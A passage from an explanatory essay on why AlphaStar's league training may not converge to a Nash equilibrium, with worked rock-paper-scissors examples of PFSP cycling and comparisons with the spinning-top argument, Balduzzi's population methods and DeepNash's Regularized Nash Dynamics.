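The proofs assume exact best responses, or responses with a known limit on their error. AlphaStar's reinforcement learning made each agent somewhat better against its current opponents, and few exploiters seem to have won 70% of their games before reaching their time limit. Nobody knows how much better a true best response would have done.

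The league also averages over past strategies differently. Fictitious play weights every past step equally, and double oracle uses the weights from an equilibrium of the game restricted to the strategies found so far. The league uses prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which weights opponents by how often they beat the agent, so the mixture changes whenever the agent does. The convergence proofs for fictitious play and double oracle don't apply to this rule.

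Both proofs concern a mixture of strategies, whereas DeepMind used a single final network for each race in its online games. (For the December 2018 matches, DeepMind drew agents from the league's Nash mixture, which was closer to the theory.) In principle, one network can do everything that a mixture can. Under Kuhn's theorem, which Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) cite in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, a player who remembers everything they have seen and done can reproduce any mixture of plans by randomising at each decision. For example, if a mixture uses a cannon rush in 10% of games, a single network can send a worker across the map in 10% of games and complete the rush whenever it has done so.

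But training doesn't necessarily produce such a network. Against any fixed mixture of opponents, at least one pure strategy scores as well as any random mixture, so an agent trained to win has no lasting reason to randomise. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play keeps some variety, but it pulls the agent towards how often humans make each choice, and those frequencies need not be those of an equilibrium.

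Fictitious play also needs an unlimited memory of past strategies. AlphaStar's league kept only periodic copies of each main agent, and a fixed-size network had to store defences against all of them.

Finally, the proofs assume that the search for a best response covers every strategy in the game, but AlphaStar started from human play, which left some strategies almost out of its reach.

### A league that contains everything and still cycles

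PFSP can cycle even when most of these conditions hold. One example is a league of three frozen players, where one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, so the league contains every pure strategy. The main agent has exact win rates and can compute exact best responses. PFSP uses f_hard with p = 2, and a draw counts as half a win.

Suppose the agent always plays rock. It scores 50% against rock, 0% against paper and 100% against scissors, which gives PFSP weights of 0.25, 1 and 0. Under these weights, the agent faces the frozen rock player in 20% of games and the paper player in 80%. The best response is scissors, which wins 80% of these games and loses 20%, for an average payoff of +0.6. If the agent switches to scissors, PFSP recalculates the weights.

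| The agent always plays | Opponents chosen by PFSP | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% rock, 80% paper | Scissors |
| Scissors | 80% rock, 20% scissors | Paper |
| Paper | 20% paper, 80% scissors | Rock |

The agent cycles from rock to scissors to paper and back to rock, and its exploitability stays at 1. Averaged over time, it plays each move equally often, which is the equilibrium strategy, but no single version plays that way.

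An agent that plays all three moves equally often scores 50% against every frozen player. PFSP then chooses the three players equally often, and no change of strategy improves the agent's score. The uniform mixture is therefore a fixed point, but an agent that always switches to a pure best response can't keep playing it.

Reinforcement learning usually takes small steps instead of jumping to an exact best response, and small steps can lower exploitability. Take an agent that plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. It scores 50% against the frozen rock player, 37.5% against paper and 62.5% against scissors, so PFSP chooses rock as the opponent in 32% of games, paper in 50% and scissors in 18%. Against this mix, playing rock would average −0.32, paper +0.14 and scissors +0.18. The exact best response is to play scissors every time, which would raise the agent's exploitability from 0.25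 to 1.

If the agent instead changes each probability by 0.3 times that move's score, it plays 40.4% rock, 29.2% paper and 30.4% scissors, and its exploitability falls to 0.10. With small enough steps, the agent keeps moving towards the uniform mixture, because the steps reduce the sum of its cubed loss rates, which is lowest there. This is a better sign for AlphaStar than the cycle, because AlphaStar's agents learned by small updates and the penalty for departing from human play discouraged them from settling on a single move.

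However, the calculation is for an agent that can adjust three probabilities directly. A neural network uses the same weights across millions of situations, so a change that helps in one can hurt in another. The result also depends on which players the league contains. If the league has only rock and paper, the same training leads to about 74% paper and 26% scissors. That agent beats both frozen players on average, but its exploitability is 0.74 because an opponent can play scissors every time.

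Duplicate opponents also pull the agent away from equilibrium. With ten frozen copies of rock and one each of paper and scissors, the agent settles at about 33% rock, 63% paper and 4% scissors. PFSP then chooses the ten copies of rock, taken together, as often as it chooses paper or scissors, so the agent has no incentive to change, but its exploitability is about 0.30. The extra copies would not affect an equilibrium computed from the table of results. AlphaStar's exploiters could rediscover the same attack and add near copies of it to the league, so even a league that contained every strategy could settle away from equilibrium. A larger p reduces this bias but concentrates training on fewer opponents.

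### The spinning-top argument

The best theoretical argument for optimism is that real games may be easier than these examples. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proposes that popular games have many cycles among mediocre strategies and few among very strong or very weak ones. If height is skill and width is the variety of strategies that counter one another, such a game is shaped like a spinning top.

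Strategies of middling skill can form extremely long cycles, in which each strategy beats the next. "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves this with strategies that use their opening moves to send each other code numbers, then play out a result arranged in advance for those numbers. The results can be arranged so that the strategies form a cycle. By the paper's estimate, players can send at least 36,000 bits in ten minutes of StarCraft, enough for a cycle of 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No league could cover a cycle that long, but these strategies play badly, and a league that starts with good players may never need to deal with them.

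The argument for convergence is simplest in a game whose strategies divide into layers of skill, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one and cycles occur only within layers. Suppose a population contains every strategy in one layer. A new strategy that beats the whole population must come from a higher layer, because a strategy from the same layer would have to beat itself. If the population contains only part of the layer, the new strategy may be one that was missing, and training can cycle within the layer. The layers get smaller near the top, so a population large enough to cover one layer remains large enough as it improves.

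In real games the layers overlap, but a weaker version of the result still holds. Strategies can be sorted into groups by computing an equilibrium, removing the strategies it uses, and repeating the process with those that remain. If a population contains every strategy in one of these groups, any strategy that beats the whole population must belong to a stronger group. AlphaStar's exploiters fit this account well because they widen the range of strategies that the main agent faces. Imitating human players also helps, because training then starts at a higher skill level, where the layers should be smaller.

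The researchers tested the idea on about 1,000 sampled strategies for each of several small games. They started with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every game, but populations above a certain size reached the strongest strategies in almost all the experiments. *JiangJun* (2023), which describes a program for Chinese chess (Xiangqi), also found that cycles are less common among players with very high or very low ratings.

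The evidence for StarCraft is weaker because its strategies came from AlphaStar's own training. The main agents formed few cycles, which is consistent with a narrow top, but the way they trained would produce few cycles anyway. No one knows how large a population StarCraft needs, and *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* acknowledges that there is no simple way to find out without searching the whole game tree.

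Go presents a harder problem for the theory. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the cyclic adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. In a game with strict layers, all three would have to belong to the same layer, although KataGo normally plays far better than any human. Defenders of the theory can reply that KataGo isn't near the top, since a program there would not lose to the adversary. If so, a high rating doesn't prove that an agent has reached the narrow part near the top. AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating doesn't prove it either, since AlphaStar still lost to cannon rushes.

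StarCraft may also have a fairly wide range of viable strategies at the highest skill levels. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* finds that in Colonel Blotto, a game where players secretly divide their resources between several battlefields, the number of strategies a player must mix keeps growing with skill. StarCraft players also divide resources without seeing all of their opponent's choices. The comparison isn't exact, because scouting lets them respond to what they discover, but the best play could still require mixing many strategies.

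### Growing populations instead of better agents

Balduzzi and colleagues offer a different reason for optimism, which is that a population can keep improving in a game with no single best agent. Adding an agent that beats the current Nash mixture always gives the population a pattern of wins and losses that no mixture of its old members could produce. Relative population performance also never falls as the population grows.

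Balduzzi and colleagues also argue against training agents on their weaknesses, which is roughly what f_hard does. In rock-paper-scissors, training rock against paper makes it more like scissors. Training all three agents this way makes them more alike. Balduzzi and colleagues instead train each agent in the Nash mixture against those it already beats or ties with, so that it becomes more specialized. In two resource-allocation games, one of them Colonel Blotto, this method produced stronger populations than self-play, fictitious play or ordinary responses to the Nash mixture.

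This criticism applies less to AlphaStar's main agents than to a whole population. When agents that specialise in rock, paper and scissors become more alike, each moves towards the uniform mixture, which is the strategy an agent should use if it has to play alone. In AlphaStar's league, exploiters supply the specialists and main agents learn to cope with all of them. This is why the small steps in the frozen league brought the agent closer to equilibrium.

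The division of work also limits what Balduzzi and colleagues' result guarantees. A league can contain a good reply to every known attack even though its main agent, which has to play alone, cannot answer them all. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that their method can fill a population with specialists whose tricks each work on only one opponent. A StarCraft league could grow this way for a long time without its main agent becoming much harder to exploit.

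### DeepNash's moving reference point

DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, has a closer connection to equilibrium theory than AlphaStar. Stratego players can't see which pieces their opponent has placed where. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash reached the level of human experts through self-play, without training on human games or using a league or search. It used an iterative method called Regularized Nash Dynamics.

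1. Choose a reference policy and change the game's rewards so that players lose points for departing from it.
2. Train until play settles at a fixed point of this modified game.
3. Make that fixed point the new reference policy and return to step 1.

In the modified game, when a player chooses move a with probability π(a), η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) is subtracted from that player's payoff and added to the opponent's. Here π_ref is the reference policy and η sets the size of the penalty. This transfer keeps the game zero-sum and stops play from cycling indefinitely. Suppose the reference policy for rock-paper-scissors is 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and η = 0.2. The fixed point is then about 35% rock, 37% paper and 28% scissors, with an exploitability of about 0.07 instead of 0.25. Using that fixed point as the new reference policy gives a second fixed point of about 32% rock, 35% paper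 and 33% scissors, with an exploitability of about 0.03.

An idealised form of the method, in which every round reaches its fixed point exactly, provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. This guarantee applies to the current policy, unlike the one for fictitious play, so a developer can use the latest network without averaging it with earlier ones.

AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play looks similar, but its reference policy never changes. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an agent with a fixed reference would stop at an exploitability of about 0.07, however long it trained. Moving the reference removes that limit, but it also gradually removes the human influence that AlphaStar needed.

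DeepNash doesn't satisfy the conditions of its proof exactly either. It uses a neural network and limited training, so it reaches each fixed point only approximately. The paper therefore describes its convergence to an approximate equilibrium in Stratego as an empirical result. Stratego is too large to calculate exploitability exactly, and DeepNash's expert-level play doesn't establish how it would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.
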